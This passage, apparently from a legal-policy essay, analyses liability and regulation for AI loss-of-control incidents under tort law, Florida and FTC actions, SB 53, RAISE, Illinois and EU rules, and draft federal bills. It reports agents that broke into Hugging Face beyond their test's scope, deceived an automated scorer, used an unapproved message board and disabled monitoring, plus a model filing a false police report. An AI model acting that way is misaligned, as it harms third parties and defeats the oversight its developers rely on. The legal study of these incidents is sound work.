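Even if a victim is identifiable and has a perfect legal claim, liability may not deter a developer when the harm exceeds what the developer owns. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzed this problem in his 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A company that cannot lose more than its assets has too little reason to take care or buy insurance, and too much reason to engage in the dangerous activity.

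Let *p* be the yearly chance of a catastrophe, *L* the damage and *A* the company's assets. The expected harm is *p* × *L*, but the expected liability is only *p* times the smaller of *L* and *A*. With a chance of 1 in 1,000, damage of $10 trillion and assets of $50 billion:

- Expected harm: 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion a year
- Expected liability: 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year

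The company therefore bears at most half a percent of the risk it creates. If it could halve the chance of catastrophe for $1 billion a year, the precaution would prevent $5 billion in expected harm, so leaving it out would be negligent under Learned Hand's test. But under strict liability, the precaution would save the company only $25 million a year. Under negligence, it could save the full $50 million in expected liability, because a company that takes due care owes nothing. Shavell showed that negligence reduces the problem for this reason, but here neither rule makes the precaution worth its cost to the company.

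Leading developers may be worth far more than $50 billion. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI puts the company's valuation at more than $850 billion. If victims could collect all of that, the expected liability would be $850 million a year, still less than a tenth of the expected harm. They could not, because the valuation reflects hopes of future profit that a catastrophe would destroy.

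The probability and damage figures are assumptions, and developers have reasons for caution besides liability. Executives care about their reputations, and they could be killed too. But the calculation weakens the argument that the prospect of lawsuits is enough to make companies prepare for the worst case.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In a 2024 article on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages in "near miss" cases. In these cases, an AI system causes real but modest harm that its developer can afford to pay for, and the same conduct could have caused a catastrophe. The punitive damages would reflect the larger risk, so the developer would pay for that risk through these smaller cases, while it still has money.

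On the same figures, if such an incident occurs in half of all years, each award would have to be about $19.9 billion to bring the company's expected payments up to $10 billion a year. If incidents come once a decade, each award would have to be $99.5 billion, about twice what the company owns. The proposal therefore closes the whole gap only if warning incidents happen at least about once every five years, and at that rate a single award would bankrupt the company. Smaller awards would still improve its incentives.

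The Constitution is a serious obstacle to very large punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensatory damages will satisfy due process. If the victim lost $5 million, an award of $19.9 billion would be nearly 4,000 times as much. Some precedent supports Weil. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) bars juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, who would include nearly all the victims of a catastrophe.

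Juries also normally need to find malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. Weil would drop that requirement, because even careful developers may create a risk they couldn't pay for. The amount would then depend almost entirely on an estimate of *p*, for which there is no track record. A tenfold error in an expert's estimate would change the award by billions of dollars.

Large awards would also give companies a reason to hide incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI might have disclosed less about their break-ins if doing so could have cost them $20 billion. Legal duties to report near misses could offset this incentive. The remedy also requires a plaintiff who has suffered a real loss and is willing to sue, which rules out the June takeover at OpenAI and, so far, the Hugging Face break-in.

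### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Public enforcers can sue without waiting for a private victim. On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court in Highlands County.

The Florida Attorney General's Office relies mainly on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which it can enforce in the public interest. The Act allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. It defines a willful violation as one the defendant "knew or should have known" was unfair or deceptive, a standard much closer to negligence than to intent. The state also claims negligence, gross negligence, product defects, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. It seeks damages, penalties and a court order.

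The original complaint is about harm to ChatGPT's users, including suicides, and violence that the chatbot allegedly assisted. It does not concern runaway agents. In one passage, however, it relies on danger without harm, arguing that ChatGPT's design is defective partly because OpenAI and Altman themselves consider human extinction a possible result. The claims against Altman depend on his own alleged decisions, such as overruling safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o.

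In late September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that draws on the agent incidents. According to *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026), the request cites systems that broke free of their constraints and hacked third parties, sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge. Dickinson Wright reports that the state wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without "third-party approved safety guardrails" and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. Such an order would restrict development before anyone was hurt, and private plaintiffs have little chance of obtaining one.

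It would also stretch the statute, because Florida's Act covers only conduct in "trade or commerce", defined as advertising, offering or distributing goods and services. ChatGPT clearly qualifies, but the Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model in a California laboratory, which arguably doesn't. Public nuisance law isn't limited to trade or commerce, but courts disagree about how far it extends. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, refusing to apply nuisance law to the marketing and sale of a lawful product.

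A federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In late October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* described the injunction request but mentioned no ruling. State prosecutors also opened a criminal investigation after reading the conversations a gunman had with ChatGPT before a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University. The Florida Attorney General's Office described the investigation as ongoing in June. It involves a human offender and identifiable victims, so it is closer to misuse than to loss of control.

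### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In mid-October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, as Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported. On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. As of November 4, it had announced no formal action against either company, according to Infobae.

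The subpoenas address the problem of victims who don't know they were harmed. The FTC can obtain internal incident records without a complaint from anyone, whereas a private plaintiff could usually get them only after suing. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. His account is hard to reconcile with the finding by Wijk and colleagues that the agents knew the Hugging Face attack was out of scope. If he is right, the FTC's case would be simpler, since a company can hardly deny responsibility for its own instructions.

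The legal basis for the FTC's investigation is the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that such investigations can end in civil penalties. But the FTC can usually obtain penalties only if a company has violated an existing order or a specific rule, so a first case would more likely produce an order about future conduct.

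Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it "causes or is likely to cause" substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. The word "likely" lets the FTC act before harm occurs. The FTC found that LabMD, a medical laboratory, had acted unfairly by leaving the records of about 9,300 patients exposed on a file-sharing network, though it had no proof that anyone had misused them. In 2016 a federal appeals court doubted that "likely" could include a low probability. Two years later the court set aside the FTC's order because it required reasonable security without specifying what LabMD had to do. A court might therefore decide that a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe doesn't make harm "likely", or that an order to contain AI systems "adequately" is too vague to enforce.

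Deception is easier to prove because the FTC can compare a company's safety claims with its internal records, without estimating how likely a disaster was. But the claims must matter to consumers, and the FTC has few claims to check if a developer says little about its internal tests.

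## Laws that already name loss of control

The FTC can check only the safety claims a developer chooses to make, but California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report certain accidents to the state. All three laws name loss of control, and so do the European Union's rules for the most capable models. These laws and rules are the most direct evidence against step 4 of the earlier argument, that no existing offense or duty applies to harm caused by loss of control.

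### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained such a model and whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

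The Act's central term is "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

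- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its release. It therefore applies to an internal research model, which the GUARD Act's offenses and traditional product liability rules would probably not cover.

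A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must address internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the developer's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

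All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- theft or alteration of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or unauthorized access to them, if someone dies or is injured as a result;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
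- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Act requires a report when loss of control injures even one person, although its planning duties concern disasters with more than 50 victims. It does not define "loss of control", so a company would have to decide for itself whether an agent it could have switched off was out of control when it hurt someone.

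The Act's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. A company commits a violation by failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework, but not by causing the harm. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one must report incidents but faces no penalty under the Act if it doesn't.

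SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against employees responsible for safety risks who disclose a specific and substantial danger to the public, and it does let those employees sue if this happens. NPR reports that California alleges OpenAI discouraged staff from speaking up about safety. If the state could prove that OpenAI did this to employees in those roles, it would have the outline of a case under SB 53.

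### "If the conduct had been committed by a human"

Murder requires malice and theft requires an intent to take someone else's property, but courts have no accepted way of finding either in software. SB 53 avoids this problem by judging the conduct as if a human had done it. If an unsupervised agent moves money out of strangers' accounts, the state does not have to show that the agent or anyone at the company meant to steal, because a person who made the same transfers would ordinarily be guilty of theft.

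This works because the clause describes an event that a company must plan for or face a civil penalty, without accusing anyone of theft. Using the same words in a criminal statute would be much harder. Even if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee", as Paul Ohm suggests, someone would still have to attribute the imaginary employee's guilt to a real defendant. The Rhode Island and New York bills that Weil describes do use the device to make the developer liable, but only in tort, where the law can require payment without blame.

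State of mind still matters under SB 53's wording. Suppose a system that manages a hospital's energy use cuts the power to a ward and patients die. A human who did this knowing that the patients depended on ventilators might be guilty of murder, but one who had no idea would be guilty of manslaughter at most, which is not on SB 53's list. A court would have to decide what the hypothetical human knew, probably by looking at what information the system had when it acted.

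This difficulty may seldom matter in practice. The legislature listed cyberattacks without the comparison to a human, although it did not define the term. It also listed evading control separately, so the deaths on the ward would count if the system had escaped its operator, whatever crime they most resembled. The comparison matters only for an unsupervised system that has neither escaped anyone's control nor carried out a cyberattack.

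### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text published by the New York State Senate defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incident the same way California's law does. The computing and revenue thresholds also match, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

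The reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. The second trigger prevents a company from postponing the deadline by delaying its conclusion. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements, and could use that power to ask about incidents that hurt nobody.

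The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stricter. It prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million. Its definition of a reportable safety incident included a model autonomously doing something that no user had requested, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The break-in at Hugging Face would have had a good chance of meeting that definition. The governor and legislature then agreed on amendments that replaced the text with something close to California's.

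The RAISE Act also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. A company might argue that the AI system's own behavior was such a factor, an argument that California's section 1714.46 forbids in civil suits. New York's ordinary tort law would decide whether the argument succeeds, because the clause preserves existing defenses without creating a new one.

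Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill's definitions also follow California's. Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, beginning in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must see unredacted documents, assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material departures from the Act's requirements. The developer must then publish a redacted copy of the audit report.

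An audit could help with a weakness of the other two laws, which rely on the company to notice and admit that it has departed from its framework. An audit might have been useful at OpenAI, where different teams had different pieces of information before the July attack. But the Illinois auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law, and a framework can be weak even if the company follows it.

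### The European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The dangers mentioned in its preamble include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves.

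Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure them against theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU definition doesn't require property damage to exceed $1 billion, as California's does.

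A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Signatories must assess four risks for every model in the group: loss of control, cyberattacks, chemical, biological and similar weapons, and harmful manipulation. The code defines loss of control as the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it sets no minimum number of victims. It also sets deadlines for the first report on an incident, including two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

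If a provider intentionally or negligently breaks these rules, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. SB 53 does not give anyone in California that power.

| Law | Trigger | Duty | Sanction | Enforcer | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
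| California SB 53 | For planning, a risk to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage; for reports, a critical safety incident | Publish and follow a framework; report within 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation | State attorney general | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Similar framework; report within 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent; file a disclosure statement | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | State attorney general; Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements | January 1, 2027 |
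| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Similar framework; report within 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent; annual independent audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | State attorney general | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A model with systemic risk; for reports, a serious incident | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control; report without undue delay | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall | European Commission | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

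The American penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies that would pay them. A company just above the revenue threshold would lose at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for one violation of SB 53, and a larger company would lose a smaller share, though the total could be higher for several violations. The European maximum rises with a company's revenue.

### Would the July break-in have to be reported?

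New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force in July 2026, but California's SB 53 was. OpenAI's agents did two of the things on its list, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading their developer's control. But nobody died or was injured, and no public account suggests damage close to $1 billion, so SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in as a loss of control.

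The state's best argument would rest on the deception provision. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to fool the automated scorer, and the agents also used an unapproved message board. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of its own staff, so the exception for tests meant to elicit such deception might not apply. A court would have to accept that the agents used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring, and that this showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's own statement would help the state with the second point, because the company called the attack evidence that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

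A later disclosure fits the provision better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Disabling a monitor clearly subverts the developer's monitoring. If the agents did this during ordinary work, no exception for tests would apply, and only deception and the increase in risk would remain in dispute.

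The state could fine OpenAI for the break-in only indirectly. SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its published framework, so the state could seek a penalty if resuming the hacking tests in July broke a promise in that framework. It could also seek one if OpenAI had misled the public about how it managed catastrophic risk. In either case, the amount would depend on the severity of the broken promise or false statement, and Hugging Face would receive none of the money.

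In Europe, the code of practice would require a signatory to report a serious cyberattack by its model within five days, even if no one was injured. But the AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model is on the market. OpenAI could argue that this exempts its unreleased research model, which did most of the hacking. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. Even if OpenAI had missed a deadline in July, the Commission could not fine providers until August 2.

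### The four cases

None of these laws is needed in Case A, where the fraudster is guilty of wire fraud and the losses are far below all of their thresholds.

In Case B, the company may not be covered. If it is running an agent it bought from someone else, it is an operator and has not trained a frontier model, so the state laws do not require it to plan or report. If it is also the developer, its position is like OpenAI's in July. The intrusion hurts nobody, and the company does not have to report it unless the agent also deceived the company in a way that increased the risk of catastrophe.

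The warning in Case C makes a violation easier to prove. A company that has seen its agents break into other systems, and has promised in a published framework to contain them, may be breaking that promise by running them again. It may also be making a misleading statement if it keeps telling the public that its tests are secure. The state does not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the access. The federal hacking charge failed because it required that proof. But if the company's framework contained no promise about such runs, the warning does not make the run a violation.

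These laws most directly describe Case D, in which a system escapes and causes deaths months later. After the first death, the developer must report a loss of control, even if everyone at the company acted reasonably and no one could be convicted. Step 4 of the argument is therefore false, because this duty applies even when no human is culpable.

However, the duty to report applies late. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only once it has caused death or bodily injury, and the same condition applies to the theft of a model's weights. The 24-hour rule does not require earlier reporting, because it applies when "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", and an escape that has hurt nobody is not yet such an incident. The provision on deception could require an earlier report if the system tricked its monitors to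 escape. But if it left through a badly configured connection, the developer could know for months that it was running on other people's computers and have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state.

The number of victims raises a second difficulty, because the harm must arise from a single incident and a system with hundreds of copies might kill a few people at a time in different countries. The state would argue that the escape was the incident, while the developer would argue that each copy caused a separate one. This does not matter for the reporting duty, because one death is enough to trigger it.

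If the developer wrote its framework honestly, followed it, and reported the deaths on time, it has no further obligations under these state laws. Families seeking compensation would have to rely on ordinary tort law, and prosecutors would have to rely on manslaughter law.

### What the laws add to a lawsuit

The state laws may still help the families indirectly. Weil worries that nobody has established what reasonable care means for a frontier model. A published framework would ease that worry by giving the plaintiff's lawyer a list of precautions the company itself considered appropriate. A breach of the framework would be useful, though not conclusive, evidence of carelessness. SB 53 expressly leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place.

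Confidentiality rules limit how much this helps an injured person. California exempts incident reports and the quarterly summaries from its public records law, and companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets and security. The state would have the most relevant papers, but the injured person would see little of them before suing.

California's legislature chose this approach deliberately. It said it intended "to create more transparency", while acknowledging that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. There is a good case for this approach, because neither regulators nor companies know which containment measures will work for the next generation of models, and a detailed safety code might soon be out of date. Large developers had already published voluntary frameworks, so the law made those promises enforceable without requiring officials to invent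 standards.

The approach also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to stop testing after any escape risks a penalty if it continues, while one that commits only to "review" an escape risks almost nothing. A developer can weaken its framework without the state's approval, as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days. The laws rely heavily on public criticism, which may discourage the vaguest language.

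### Enforcement so far

As of mid-November 2026, no attorney general was publicly known to have collected a penalty under any of the three state laws, two of which had not taken effect. Neither claim in California's suit against OpenAI depends on SB 53's thresholds. A breach of SB 53 could support the unfair competition claim, but the state can win without one.

The penalty for unfair competition is smaller, at $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Courts can also count violations in other ways, such as by the number of consumers misled, which could make the total much larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK. That could cost the company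 far more than either penalty.

The suit shows that the reporting duty has revealed little. The California attorney general's office says it does not know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. The office had to subpoena information that a broader reporting law might have produced automatically. Other states also lack information, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of attorneys general seeking answers about the July incident.

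Both the state and the company now want SB 53 to cover more. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He also asked about outside evaluators and a "kill switch", which had been part of a stricter bill he vetoed in 2024. California published its recommendations on November 18. They include safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026), but are not yet law.

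OpenAI has proposed that companies monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face attack closely fits that description. The proposal would require companies to monitor for such conduct, but would not make them pay for harm the monitoring finds.

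### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, among members of Congress. The bill uses California's thresholds but adds a power to stop a model before the harm occurs.

According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above those thresholds. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's evasion of its developer's controls. The process would have several steps:

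1. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically assess the developer and its models.
2. An evaluator that finds an "imminent enumerated risk" reports it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
3. The department asks a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.
4. The judge decides. No other federal agency or officer may suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

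Developers would also have to publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. In return, the bill would override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Those rules make up most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law.

The proposed power would do more than any of the state laws to address danger that has not yet caused harm. The judge would consider only how likely and how serious the threat was, so neither a culpable person nor a victim would be necessary. But the word "imminent" would make the power hard to use. After the July attack, the government would have had to show that another run might soon cause a disaster thousands of times worse than anything at Hugging Face. The attack also lasted about two and a half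 days, which is less time than an evaluator would be allowed for filing its report. In Case D, an order would be useful only before the system escaped, because a developer that has lost control of a model cannot obey an order to suspend it.

The reaction from people who want stricter regulation was mostly hostile. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected several responses in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Ketan Ramakrishnan called the draft "astonishingly bad". Mowshowitz objected that it would give up important state laws in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement, and suspected Anthropic feared having rules enforced against itself.

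Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was more favorable, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would give regulators much more power to write rules and stop dangerous models. He also saw a reason for caution about emergency powers, since a president hostile to one company could easily abuse them. Anthropic had some experience of this when the government's export controls forced it to suspend access to two of its models from June 12 to July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible answer to that concern, but it does not explain why the threshold should also be so high, because a judge could prevent abuse under a lower one.

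Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. In the reply, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he says Anthropic will narrow the override so that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He also says the draft preserves "the role of state common law on liability". If so, the negligence and strict liability claims discussed earlier would survive, and the main loss would be the state duties to plan and report.

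That trade would do less damage than the critics suggest if the federal reporting duty covered incidents like the one in July, and more if it copied SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The Senate has a competing draft by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, and Democrats have largely resisted overriding state AI laws. On November 5, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described Anthropic's text as "an early, private draft".

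## What a statute would have to add

The American laws that mention loss of control do not directly punish a company whose agent breaks into a stranger's computer, even if the company had been warned. They also do not require a developer to report an escaped system until it hurts someone. To close those gaps, a legislature would have to define the event, decide who is responsible for it, and choose what fault to require and how early the law applies. It would also need to set duties for the hours after an incident, provide an enforcer who can act without a victim, and create a penalty that matters even to a company that could cause more harm than its assets would cover. Several bills in Congress resolve these questions differently, and every option has drawbacks.

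### The event

Hacking and fraud laws are based on a person's actions. In Case B no person did anything resembling a break-in, so a statute covering it would have to address what the system did.

The simplest statute would list the acts it covers, such as entering a computer without permission or moving money out of someone's account. A prosecutor can prove these acts from logs without having to establish the software's intent. But drafters will leave out some acts, and few would have thought to list a false report of a homicide, which one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police.

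A legislature could instead extend SB 53's comparison with a human offender to the whole criminal code. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the Institute for Law & AI, calls this the "Fictive Approach" and contrasts it with an "Actual Approach", in which AI agents themselves owe legal duties and can break them. Under the Fictive Approach, a court must decide what the imaginary human knew. The Actual Approach requires the legislature to create a new kind of legal actor first, which is a lot of work if the statute only needs to describe an event.

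Another option is to define the event by the system's goal. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This is close to what researchers worry about, but an unintended goal is hard to prove. OpenAI's first account of the agents at Hugging Face agreed with that of Wijk and colleagues about what the agents had done, but differed about what goal they were pursuing. The definition also fits Case B badly, because the agent there pursues the goal the company gave it and only its methods are wrong. The bill's examples partly fix this by including a system that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting.

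### Who answers

Several parties may be involved with a single agent. Dickinson Wright lists the developer, the vendor that packaged the model as a product, the business that gave the agent its credentials, and the employee who started it, sometimes without the legal department's knowledge.

A statute that makes only the operator liable would place liability on the party that chose the task and can usually stop the run. But operators rarely have the means to test a model in depth, and some are very small. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that agents have tried to take unauthorized actions in bank accounts, and that some financial institutions hold customers responsible if they gave the agents access. In November, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, who should be responsible for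 an agent's unauthorized transfer, and she declined to take a position. A household that lets an AI assistant pay its bills would count as an operator, so a criminal statute should probably cover only businesses.

If only the developer is liable, responsibility falls on the party that knows the model best but can't see what access each customer grants. The AI LEAD Act would make both developers and deployers potentially liable in civil cases. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent. The victim would then have a defendant who can pay, but a careless deployer may escape liability. A criminal statute cannot excuse a deployer because the developer can pay, since each defendant is responsible for its own fault.

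A statute would also have to cover copied weights. Someone who steals or downloads a model and runs it is operating that copy, and the statute can define "operator" to include them. A company that finds a runaway system on its servers is a harder case, because it is physically running the system without having chosen to. A fair rule would impose no duty on the company until it learns of the copy, and would then require it to help remove the copy.

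### Fault in an earlier choice

Under the federal hacking law, a prosecutor must show that a person intended to access the computer. A new offense could instead punish an earlier choice, such as starting an agent, continuing to run it or removing its safeguards. Covering continued operation matters because staff often learn of the danger only after launch.

The legislature must then choose the state of mind the offense requires. Recklessness would cover Case C if someone at the company saw the risk. A "reason to know" standard is close to negligence and would also cover a company whose teams each knew some of the relevant facts but never combined them. But people could then go to prison for a danger they never noticed, which American courts accept only when a legislature's intent is clear.

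The statute would also have to specify what the company must know. Every leading developer knows that its best models *can* hack, because it tests them for that. If knowing this is enough, the knowledge element is always satisfied, and every case depends on whether the safeguards were reasonable. If the company must know that the system is *likely* to break in, the prosecutor needs something like the warning in Case C.

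A crime of removing safeguards would be easier to prove. Rep. Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, that would impose criminal penalties on AI company employees who disable technical safeguards (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). But evaluators lower safeguards on purpose to learn what a model can do, as OpenAI did before the July attack. The offense would need an exception for contained tests, and that exception might have covered the attack, which began in a test that OpenAI believed was contained.

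### A trigger that does not wait for mass harm

The Kill Switch Act would set its thresholds at 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, lower than SB 53's planning threshold. It would also add triggers that require no injury, such as sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding an action from a monitor.

A statute that required a report of every safeguard breach would overwhelm the agency that receives the reports. Dickinson Wright quotes Florida's allegation that by late September developers were looking into tens of thousands of instances in which their products bypassed guardrails, escaped sandboxes or did something similar. Few of those would interest anyone outside the companies. A legislature could require a short notice when a system enters somebody else's computer or runs where its operator can't stop it, and a full investigation only if the incident injures someone or causes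 large losses.

### Containing, reporting and keeping evidence

Criminal law already punishes people who create a danger innocently and then ignore it. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter in England fell asleep while smoking, woke to find his mattress smoldering and went to sleep in another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger and failed to do what he could about it. American hit-and-run laws similarly require drivers to stop and identify themselves after a crash, even if they did nothing wrong. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Supreme Court held that such a law did not violate the privilege against self-incrimination.

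Such a duty suits Case D better than most criminal law does, because it depends on what the developer did after learning of the escape, not on whether anyone was at fault for it. The developer may be unable to stop the system, but it can still warn the owners of the machines and tell the authorities what to look for.

A statute would also have to ensure that evidence is preserved. At a Senate hearing in September, Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, recommended preserving agents' "chain of thought", the written reasoning that a model produces as it works (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Preservation carries risks, because the transcripts may contain customers' data and the stored weights of a dangerous model could be stolen.

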